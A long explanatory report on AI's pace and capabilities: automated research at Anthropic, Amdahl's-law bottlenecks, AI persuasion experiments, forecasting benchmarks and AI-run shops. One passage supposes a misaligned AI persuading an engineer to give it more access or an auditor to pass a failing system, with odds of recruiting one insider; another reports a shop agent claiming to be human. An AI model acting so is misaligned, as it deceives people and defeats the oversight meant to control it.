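In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, which might rate Claude too favorably or count it as leading work when it did most of the typing but didn't decide what to do. People outside the company can't rate the same work themselves because it is confidential.

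The rise is more informative than the level, as long as the raters applied the same standard in both months. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and expects Claude to lead most of the research by mid-2027 and perhaps nearly all of it by the end of the year. Six months is a short record to extrapolate from, and the last tasks to automate may be the hardest. McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

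### The bottleneck calculation

Suppose a project takes ten years, with four spent thinking and six spent building, testing and waiting. If an AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, those four years shrink to about two weeks. The other six don't change, so the project takes 6.04 years, which is about 1.7 times as fast as before.

The general formula, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, is

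speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the project that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. Here p is 0.4 and s is 100, so the speed-up is 1/(0.6 + 0.004), or 1.66. The share matters much more than the speed:

| Thinking as a share of the project | Speed-up if thinking is 100 times faster | Speed-up if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
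| 80% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |

Moderna's Covid vaccine is an extreme case of a technology that took far less time to design than to test. The company and its government partners settled on the design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved two days. Institutions saved far more time by overlapping the trials, recruiting 30,000 volunteers within a few months and building up production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked.

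The formula also helps to interpret Anthropic's numbers. If Claude led 26% of the work and that part took no time, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To reach METR's estimate of a twofold speedup, AI would also have to speed up much of the work that people lead, which fits what the staff told METR.

But the formula assumes that people keep doing the slow parts in the same proportion, and at Anthropic they haven't. The company reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. If half of their work wasn't coding, and each piece of code still needed the same amount of that other work, producing code instantly would only have doubled their output. METR's Thomas Kwa argues from the eightfold rise that coding agents alone probably make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree,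 and people may merge less valuable code when writing it takes almost no effort. Even so, a team that can produce code this easily can build five versions of a feature and keep the best one instead of holding a meeting to choose between them.

### Which technologies escape the limit

Software is the technology least delayed by physical testing, because a computer can test a program as well as write it. An attack on a computer network also avoids this delay, and it doesn't depend on adoption because the victim doesn't have to agree to it. For these technologies, thinking may be 95% or 99% of the work, and an AI that thought 100 times faster could finish a year's project in one to three weeks.

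AI research only partly avoids the delays of testing. Its tests run on computers, but the biggest training runs still take months, and a company has only so many chips. Some new methods also help mainly at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and runs 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A company that stopped getting more chips would miss much of the benefit of such methods. If AI research does keep speeding itself up through better software alone, as some people expect, this limit would slow it down, though Davidson thinks the effect is probably small. METR saw no sign that Anthropic would hit a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several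 times during the investigation.

Physical products can avoid long delays when the factory already exists. AlphaEvolve's circuit needed no new kind of factory because it was a small change to a chip that Google was going to make anyway. A new kind of battery may need new machines, new suppliers and ten years of evidence that it doesn't catch fire. AI can shorten some of this by simulating the tests or running robots day and night, but it is hard to speed up a ten-year test of how batteries age without already knowing how they age.

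Someone who wants to cause harm can skip most of the adoption stage and some of the testing. Phase 3 trials, recalls and freeway bans exist to protect people, and a person making a weapon doesn't need to show that it is safe or persuade anyone to buy it. They can still fail at production. Aum Shinrikyo didn't have to invent sarin, the nerve gas it used, because German chemists had discovered it in 1938, but the plant the cult built to make it by the tonne never worked properly.

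## Is AI more persuasive than professional persuaders and campaigns?

Most people who want to change the world need others to agree to it, although someone building a weapon doesn't need customers. A company with a new battery needs regulators to approve it and carmakers to buy it, and a Senate candidate may need a few million votes. An AI that was good at getting agreement could do a lot without its own means of acting, because people would act on its behalf.

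In typed conversations, AI now changes people's minds more than the human experts that researchers have tested it against. Nobody has shown that it can out-persuade a campaign, a church or a newspaper, which do much of their persuading outside typed conversations.

### Debaters and canvassers

The strongest evidence comes from *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose the most flattering analysis afterwards.

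In three of the experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. They weren't told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders were skilled and had good reasons to try hard. The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people who competed over three weeks. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically each held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

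| Human persuaders | How many | How far they moved opinion | How much further AI moved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Championship debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

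The debaters' coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching didn't clearly make them more persuasive. The best individual in the first two experiments, a coached debater, moved opinion by an estimated 9.9 points, while AI averaged about 14.

In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People gave 21.3 pence more than the control group after talking to Claude and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. Claude was about three times as effective, though the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

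Outside the laboratory, the canvassers' firm had also raised about £824,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, from 22,583 donors who gave an average of £36.50 each. The firm had to find those donors itself, whereas the researchers supplied both the participants in the experiment and the money that participants gave away.

### Why the AI won

The AI mostly won by writing more. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to about 55 words per message and made it wait about 92 seconds before each one. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

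The researchers think the extra words helped because they contained more information. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed, such as what a policy would cost, and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far the groups moved opinion. The number of *accurate* claims accounted for less, 75%, and participants could hardly tell which partners had made false claims.

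Thirteen group averages can't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, and the results of another experiment don't fully fit that explanation. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave several models the same instruction to persuade with information. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made OpenAI's GPT models substantially less so.

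If speed is the main reason AI won, the contest partly tested typing speed. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, while people speak at roughly 150. The website also stopped them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaign could do both, and could have researchers look up facts for each writer. The paper's November 2026 revision limits its conclusion to text-based conversation with the kinds of expert it tested, and acknowledges that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better.

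AI's speed and low cost are still advantages for anyone who wants to persuade people online. Canvassers in the study earned £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost about £33. In a smaller experiment from 2025, the computing for each AI conversation cost about 5 cents.

### What lasts, and what people do

Most of the change in opinion wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and talking to Claude no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

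A campaign in its last month needs an effect that lasts weeks. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier experiment led by Hackenburg, found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about a third remained after a month in an American study.

That American study was part of a set of experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which a chatbot argued for one of the leading candidates. When the researchers asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day, about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland had switched, and one in 25 in the United States. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, pointed out that people's voting intentions can differ from how they actually vote.

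AI can change people's actions as well as their stated opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour, such as signing petitions. But AI's effects on opinions and on actions can be unrelated. Fact-heavy conversations, which are the best at changing opinions, were less effective at getting people to act. A campaign that wants people to act might therefore pick the wrong chatbot if it chooses by how well each one changes opinions.

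### Eight weeks of hidden argument

The people in these experiments had sat down for a paid conversation on a subject the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday life in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- One group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without telling them that it was trying to persuade them.
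- Another used an ordinary chatbot.
- The last used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force users to debate.

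A likely reason for the difference is that the subject seldom came up. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets gives it few chances to mention the minimum wage. A chatbot could raise the subject unprompted, but users might notice and stop trusting it. The experiment covered only one policy, and a hidden slant might have more effect on questions people often ask, such as which phone to buy.

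### Most people don't reply

Campaigns that used AI to text voters in the 2026 American midterm elections had the same difficulty. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and had about 400 conversations, a rate of 1.7%. Vector Political, a Democratic consulting firm, sent more than 3 million texts and had about 35,000 conversations, or 1.2%. A partner at the firm said that between 10% and 20% of the people who replied kept the conversation going for at least an hour.

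Paying people doesn't solve the problem of getting their attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered a dollar for a conversation with a chatbot. The advertisement reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. Simon (2026), an Oxford researcher, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Getting attention may become harder still if people's AI assistants start to filter persuasive messages.

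*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) contrasts the strong experimental results with a lack of evidence that AI has persuaded many people outside experiments. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that sponsors, mostly Republican, spent over $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, but the Democrats won easily. This is weak evidence about how persuasive AI is in conversation, because the advertisements were images and videos, many of them too absurd to believe. We also don't know how the Republicans would have done without them.

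Even if AI conversations worked as well in the midterms as they do in experiments, the effect would probably be too small to see in the election results. If each of Vector's 35,000 conversations had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, they would have gained about 1,750 votes across many races. Tadepalli treats the missing effect as a warning that AI's test results may not carry over to other messy work, such as research. A simpler explanation is that few people have had these conversations yet.

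An experiment with undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit might have given better evidence, but it ended early. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) could analyse the accounts' tactics but not how many people changed their minds.

### Counting the votes

The number of votes a persuader gains is roughly the number of people reached, times the share who will talk, times the average effect of a conversation, times the share of the effect that lasts. Suppose a campaign texts 10 million voters and 1.5% of them, or 150,000 people, talk to its AI. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues in 2025, support for an immigration policy rose by about 13 points immediately after a conversation, and about 5 points remained a month later. If votes shifted as much as support for the policy did, the campaign would gain 19,500 supporters at first and keep 7,500 of them.

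That would decide a very close election. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. But 7,500 is less than a tenth of one percent of the people the campaign texted.

A video advertisement that viewers can't skip had about the same effect in the experiment as the chatbot, but it would be much weaker in real life because people look away. Twelve experts guessed how much of the effect would remain outside the experiment. Their median guess was 14%, or 0.7 of the original 5 points, and their lowest was 1%.

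The table compares these methods. It also includes a chatbot that its owner secretly slants and half the voters use every day, assuming the 1-point effect that Velez and colleagues found.

| Method | People reached | Share who take part | Effect that lasts | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversations by text | 10 million | 1.5% | 5 points | 7,500 |
| Video ad, median expert estimate | 10 million | 100% | 0.7 points | 70,000 |
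| Video ad, lowest expert estimate | 10 million | 100% | 0.05 points | 5,000 |
| Everyday chatbot with a hidden slant | 10 million | 50% | 1 point | 50,000 |

None of these numbers is a forecast. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which real campaign advertisements moved vote choice by 0.7 points. That estimate matches the median expert's figure, but it wasn't distinguishable from zero. The last row depends on the assumptions that the 1-point shift lasts until polling day and that it carries over from a policy to a candidate. Velez and colleagues didn't set out to test either assumption.

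Newer models would improve the first row of the table. AI now persuades people more than advertisements do, provided they watch or read the material. In the 2026 experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, AI moved opinion on immigration by 20.3 points, while a short video moved it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, AI moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a campaign advertisement. The advertisement's figure comes from an earlier study because a technical fault left viewers with a blank page.

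A campaign that reaches people by text would gain more from a higher reply rate than from a more persuasive AI, however much AI persuasion could improve. Doubling the AI's effect would raise its total from 7,500 votes to 15,000. Even an AI that permanently won over everyone it talked to could gain at most 150,000 votes, because 98.5% of voters never talk to it. With today's 5-point lasting effect, the AI would match the median advertisement's 70,000 votes if 14% of voters were willing to talk to it.

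### Has an AI ever competed with a campaign?

No published experiment appears to have compared an AI system with a whole campaign. The closest is a simulation in a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, which estimates that AI conversations would cost $48 to $74 for each vote gained, compared with $100 for video advertisements.

That comparison makes AI look better than the evidence supports. To get $100 per vote, the researchers used the experts' lowest guess about how well advertisements work in real life. With the median guess, the figure would be about $7. They made no similar reduction for the chatbot, although they noticed that people who reached it through Meta were less engaged than the paid participants in their experiments. They acknowledge both assumptions, and also conclude that advertising is much easier to expand.

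A direct test could use a referendum. A campaign group could randomly assign half of a country's counties to an AI organisation and the rest to its usual staff. Both teams would have the same budget and could buy advertisements, send texts or hire people to knock on doors. Officials already count votes by county, so the researchers wouldn't need to survey voters.

An AI might not have to be very persuasive to outperform a campaign. Field experiments often find that campaign contact in general elections changes few minds, and campaigns put much of their effort into raising money and getting existing supporters to vote. But campaigns also have to decide which of these activities to spend on, and an AI that wrote very persuasive messages could still do worse than a campaign if it sent them to people who had already voted.

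### Repetition, trust and belonging

Other institutions persuade over much longer periods. A woman who has gone to the same church every week for thirty years has heard about 1,500 sermons. The other members share her beliefs and bring her food when she is ill, so she might lose her friends if she changed her mind about God. An experiment with a 14-minute conversation between strangers can't test an AI against this kind of influence.

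The limited evidence suggests that AI is better at creating doubt than conviction. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but the same AI couldn't make people more confident in what they already believed. A campaign can use doubt against its opponents, but a church or political party also needs members who are sure enough of their beliefs to give it their time.

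Trust may be less of an obstacle. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes four experiments in which people were more open to an opposing view if they thought it came from an AI rather than a person. The partner at Vector described a woman who texted with the firm's AI for half an hour or more, then told it about her parents' racism and wrote that she had never told anyone before. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages from people we know can be unusually effective, and that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people we know.

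AI could also give each person a different argument instead of showing everyone the same message, but it is unclear how much this helps. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message from the same model. But Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailoring a message nor letting people discuss it had much more effect than one generic message. If Argyle and colleagues are right, much of the benefit of giving every citizen a personal KGB agent, as Leahy describes, would have to come from bribes and blackmail rather than tailored arguments.

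Companies that run popular chatbots have reach, as newspapers do, and they don't need to text anyone because users come to them. They can also decide which positions their models will argue for. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), published on Princeton's CITP Blog, reports an audit of real users' accounts. ChatGPT named a preferred candidate in 2 of 576 answers before the midterms and in 34 of 616 afterward. Before the election, it cited an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built in in 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice, but it stopped citing that source after the election.

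A chatbot with a small effect and a huge audience could therefore matter more than a very skilled persuader with a tiny one. This advantage comes from the company's existing users, so a rival with an equally persuasive model and no users would have almost none of it. The aim of changing people's opinions would also come from people. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, models moved opinion by about 3.5 points when researchers told them to argue a side, and had no detectable effect when the models simply discussed the issue.

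### Persuading one person

Rather than win an election, a misaligned AI might only need to persuade one engineer to give it more access, or one auditor to approve a system that should fail the audit. Such people already talk to AI at work, so the low reply rates that limit campaigns wouldn't protect them.

A small chance of persuading each person also matters more when one success is enough. An AI with a 1% chance of recruiting each person it approached would have a 95% chance of recruiting at least one out of 300 (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95), whereas a campaign that converted 1% of 300 people would gain only three votes.

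We can't tell from the experiments whether 1% is realistic. Participants risked nothing by changing an answer about British policy, and giving away part of a £1 bonus cost them pennies, but an engineer who broke the rules could lose her job. She could also ask a colleague about the AI's argument, which participants in a timed chat had little chance to do. And each of the other 299 people could report the attempt, so the AI would have to persuade them to keep quiet as well.

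## Can AI forecast, plan and run an organisation?

To persuade an engineer to help it, an AI would first have to choose the right engineer, predict how she would react, and have a use for her help. Organisations make similar judgments all the time. A charity has to estimate how much its Christmas appeal will raise before it can hire staff for January, and someone then has to manage them.

The best AI systems now forecast world events over periods of a few months about as well as the best human forecasters, but the AI agents that have run real shops have mostly lost money. Teams of agents can achieve more than a single agent, but in one set of experiments they behaved less ethically.

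### How to score a forecast

The Brier score measures how far a forecaster's probabilities were from what happened. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the squared difference between that number and the forecaster's probability, averaged over all the questions, so lower is better.

Suppose a forecaster says there is a 70% chance that a strike will close a port on Monday. If the port closes, she scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it stays open, she scores 0.7² = 0.49. Someone who says 50% about everything always scores 0.25.

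Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score, where lower is better. If the true chance is 70%, forecasting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Forecasting 90% to sound more decisive gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as forecasting 50% every time.

### AI against the best forecasters

Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away.

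ForecastBench is the main benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, made by Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several language models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections.

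The human forecasts in this comparison are old, though. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of ForecastBench's data, reports that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024. Most of the AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for how hard each set of questions was. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares constantly improving AI systems with two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial reason to object, but the institute accepts that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

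The forecasting website Metaculus runs a fairer contest. Ten professional forecasters and ten bots answer the same questions in the same months, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions, combines each side's forecasts (usually by taking the median) and scores one team against the other. A score below zero means the people won:

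| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The professionals led the bots, but by so little, compared with how much scores vary from question to question, that the lead could easily be luck. In the spring, the professionals beat the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins tended to be larger.

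The human baseline here is a small crowd, which is usually harder to beat than one of its members. But the best individuals are still ahead of the best bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

Adding more bots made the team worse. A team of all 274 scored −12.1, partly because many of them are weak forecasters. Bots may also make the same mistakes, which limits how much averaging helps. If ten equally good forecasters make independent errors, averaging removes 90% of the squared error. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging removes only 18%, and averaging a million such forecasters would remove no more than 20%. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI agents picked the same most likely result in 92% of the 104 matches, so a committee of all four would have made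 nearly the same picks as any one of them.

Bots also came first, second and fifth among the hundreds of entrants in an open contest, the Metaculus Cup, in September 2026, Hindustan Times reports. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. This is weaker evidence than the contest with the professionals, because the people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

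### AI against the market

A prediction market is more like an institution than ten forecasters are, because its price combines the bets of many people, who lose money when they are wrong.

ForecastBench gives its participants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who only copied this price would score 70.9 on the Brier Index, a version of the Brier score on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always says 50% gets 50. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Nearly all their apparent skill therefore came from the market price, and they would have scored higher by copying it.

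Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did demonstrably worse than the market price they were shown. None did demonstrably better after correction for the number of tests, though two came close. These were Cassi's system, at 76.6, and the superforecasters, at 75.6, who had also seen the prices. Many of the others are older models, so the count reflects the history of AI forecasting more than the performance of the best current systems. But some recent agents also rely on the market. In the World Cup study, the agents' probabilities for each match correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99.

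*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested agents that could not look up prediction markets. The agents forecast 287 events as if the date were 1 July 2026. They could search for news and web pages from before that date, but the search tool blocked prediction market sites. On the 54 questions linked to the market Polymarket, the leading agents matched the market and the best three scored slightly above it, though a slight lead on 54 questions means little. The agents matched the market by doing their own research, and the models that read the most pages gained the most from it.

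The same agents did worse than a forecast of 50% on about a quarter of all the questions. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who said 75% every time would do so, because the less likely outcome would happen a quarter of the time. The reasons for the misses are more informative than their frequency. Wang and colleagues found agents that trusted unofficial reports over newer official statements, followed a public consensus that turned out to be wrong, or applied correct evidence to the wrong case.

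Some developers have used their systems to bet real money. FutureSearch used its AI to find mispriced bets on the prediction market Kalshi, and a $100,000 portfolio grew by 6% between June and September. A developer at another firm, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Hindustan Times notes that this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of how an ordinary AI bettor would do.

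Even when an AI can't see market prices, people do much of the work behind its forecasts, because it relies on information that reporters and statisticians gather and publish. An intelligence agency also has sources that nobody else can read. No published test appears to have compared an AI with a whole intelligence agency or a central bank's forecasting department.

### From forecasts to plans

To plan, an organisation has to predict what will happen if it does one thing rather than another. A charity, for example, cares more about whether donations will rise if it doubles its advertising than about whether they will rise next year.

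AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year ago, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Experts at the institute expect steady improvement but think AI is still behind the top superforecasters. They are working on a benchmark that should give a better answer.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose the charity would double its advertising only in a good year, when it had money to spare. Donations would probably rise that year anyway, so the forecast "donations will rise if you double advertising" could be true even if the extra advertisements did nothing. Nobody can rerun the year without them to find out. The institute is therefore testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload an old position, change one decision and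 see what difference it makes.

We also don't know how well AI forecasts events years away, because the Metaculus Cup covers only a few months and capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check their five-year forecasts. Forecasters, both human and AI, do unusually badly on questions about AI itself. In the summer of 2026, the top ones put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems that year at only 5%. A government that relied on such forecasts to decide when to prepare for more capable systems would have prepared too late.

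The clearest advantage of AI is cost. A forecast from a team of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At $5 each, the charity could buy 2,000 forecasts for the price of one from the team, and ask about every version of its plan. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a post on the blog Telling the Future, says an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take its author a week. The author works with Preseen, whose agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question. He also finds that the agents are sometimes overconfident and miss connections that other forecasters would make, and he considers it an open question how much human supervision they still need.

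### A simulated year in business

Running a business requires thousands of small decisions that have to fit together. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests this by having a model run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The score is the money in its bank account at the end, averaged over five runs. These were the leaders in September 2026:

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
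| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 |

The leaderboard has no human score, so we can't tell whether $15,515 is a good result for a year. In the first version of the benchmark, from 2025, one human volunteer played for five hours and finished with $844, while the best model at the time averaged about $2,200. One beginner's attempt is a very low baseline and doesn't show how well a retail chain would do.

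### Real shops with AI managers

Andon Labs, a startup in San Francisco, also runs real businesses with AI managers. Its first was a small shop in Anthropic's offices, managed by a version of Claude named Claudius in an experiment called Project Vend. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Claudius lost money at first, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let Anthropic's staff talk it into steep discounts. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters at The Wall Street Journal manipulated a similar machine into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt.

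These customers needed no technical skill; they just kept asking. A human shopkeeper would have refused after the second or third free item, but the models of 2025 had learned to be helpful to whoever was talking to them. This is partly a failure of competence and partly one of motive, since a manager who would rather please the customer than make a profit has the wrong goal.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a proper shop, Andon Market, in an expensive part of San Francisco. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a bank card and an instruction to make a profit. Luna initially ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much weaker model than the best ones available now. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which draws on reporting by The New York Times, lists some of what followed:

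- Luna kept ordering candles, in every size and scent.
- It ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet, then put them on sale in the shop.
- Mistakes in the staff rota closed the shop for several days.
- The goods had no price labels, so customers had to pick up a phone and ask Luna what each item cost.

Any of these problems could happen in a shop with a bad human manager. The problem with the rota is the most informative, because making a rota is easy. Luna had trouble remembering its earlier decisions and sticking to them, and a shop depends on somebody doing that every day.

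Early reports disagreed about whether the shop was profitable. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026) described Luna as "reportedly profitable" in late April. But bzh.life, relaying Bloomberg, put the shop's losses at about $13,000, and a reporter who visited in September, whose account Slashdot links to, found it still losing money. Luna calculated that the shop needs to take in about $500 a day to break even. If that means sales, the estimate looks too low, because rent costs $250 a day ($7,500 a month) and one assistant costs $184 (eight hours at $23), which leaves $66 a day for electricity, tax and stock.

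People also did more of the work than the phrase "AI-run shop" suggests:

| Job at Andon Market | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the stock and setting prices | Luna |
| Finding decorators, instructing them by phone and paying them | Luna |
| Writing the job advertisements and interviewing applicants | Luna |
| Signing the lease and getting the permits | Andon Labs |
| Legally employing the staff, and sorting out their pay when Luna cancelled a shift | Andon Labs |
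| Opening up, filling the shelves and watching for thieves | Two shop assistants |

Some of this help is needed because software can't sign a lease or stock a shelf. People also help with tasks that the AI can do but does badly. For example, Luna scheduled too few people for busy weekends and changed the rota after a discussion with the team.

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in the same month, with an agent called Mona as manager. Mona found the suppliers, set the menu, hired the only on-site employee and filed the paperwork for food licensing and tax. It runs about once every 30 minutes and does nothing in between, so it is almost certainly inactive when a customer walks in. A visitor who had walked past the entrance twice emailed Mona about the poor signs, but got no reply during his visit.

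These businesses are demonstrations, and none was compared with a similar shop run by a human manager. Many new shops lose money in their first months. Some customers also came because an AI was in charge, a boost to sales that later AI-run shops couldn't rely on. The trials are still useful as a record of failures, most of which involved memory, consistency and firmness rather than a lack of knowledge about retail.

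### Paid professional work

Two benchmarks from 2025 test AI on the kind of work that companies pay for, but not on running an organisation. Their results were very different.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests AI on tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals averaging 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and other professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. When OpenAI published the benchmark in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in just under 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

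The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 complete projects that freelancers had been paid to do, including animations, architectural plans and video games. The freelancers took about 29 hours per project on average. In the first results, from October 2025, the best AI agent produced work that a reasonable client would accept on only 2.5% of the projects. Common failures were corrupt files, missing parts and poor visual quality.

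The agents in those first results were much weaker than today's, so the 2.5% is a poor guide to what AI can do in December 2026. The gap between the two benchmarks is still useful. On GDPval, the AI produces one document from materials someone has already gathered, while on the Remote Labor Index it has to produce every part of a project and make the parts fit together. One unusable file can ruin the whole delivery.

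Both compare an AI with one worker. People also supply the brief, and in GDPval they choose the reference files. This removes most of the organisational difficulty that Barres and colleagues describe. A firm that could use AI to do 83% of its tasks this well would still need somebody to find clients, decide which tasks were worth doing and identify the 17% that the AI could not do as well.

### When agents work as a team

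If one agent struggles to keep a shop's rota accurate, a group might do better, with one agent making the rota and another checking it. OpenAI's use of 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem shows that very large groups can work together when the goal is exact and a computer can check the answer.

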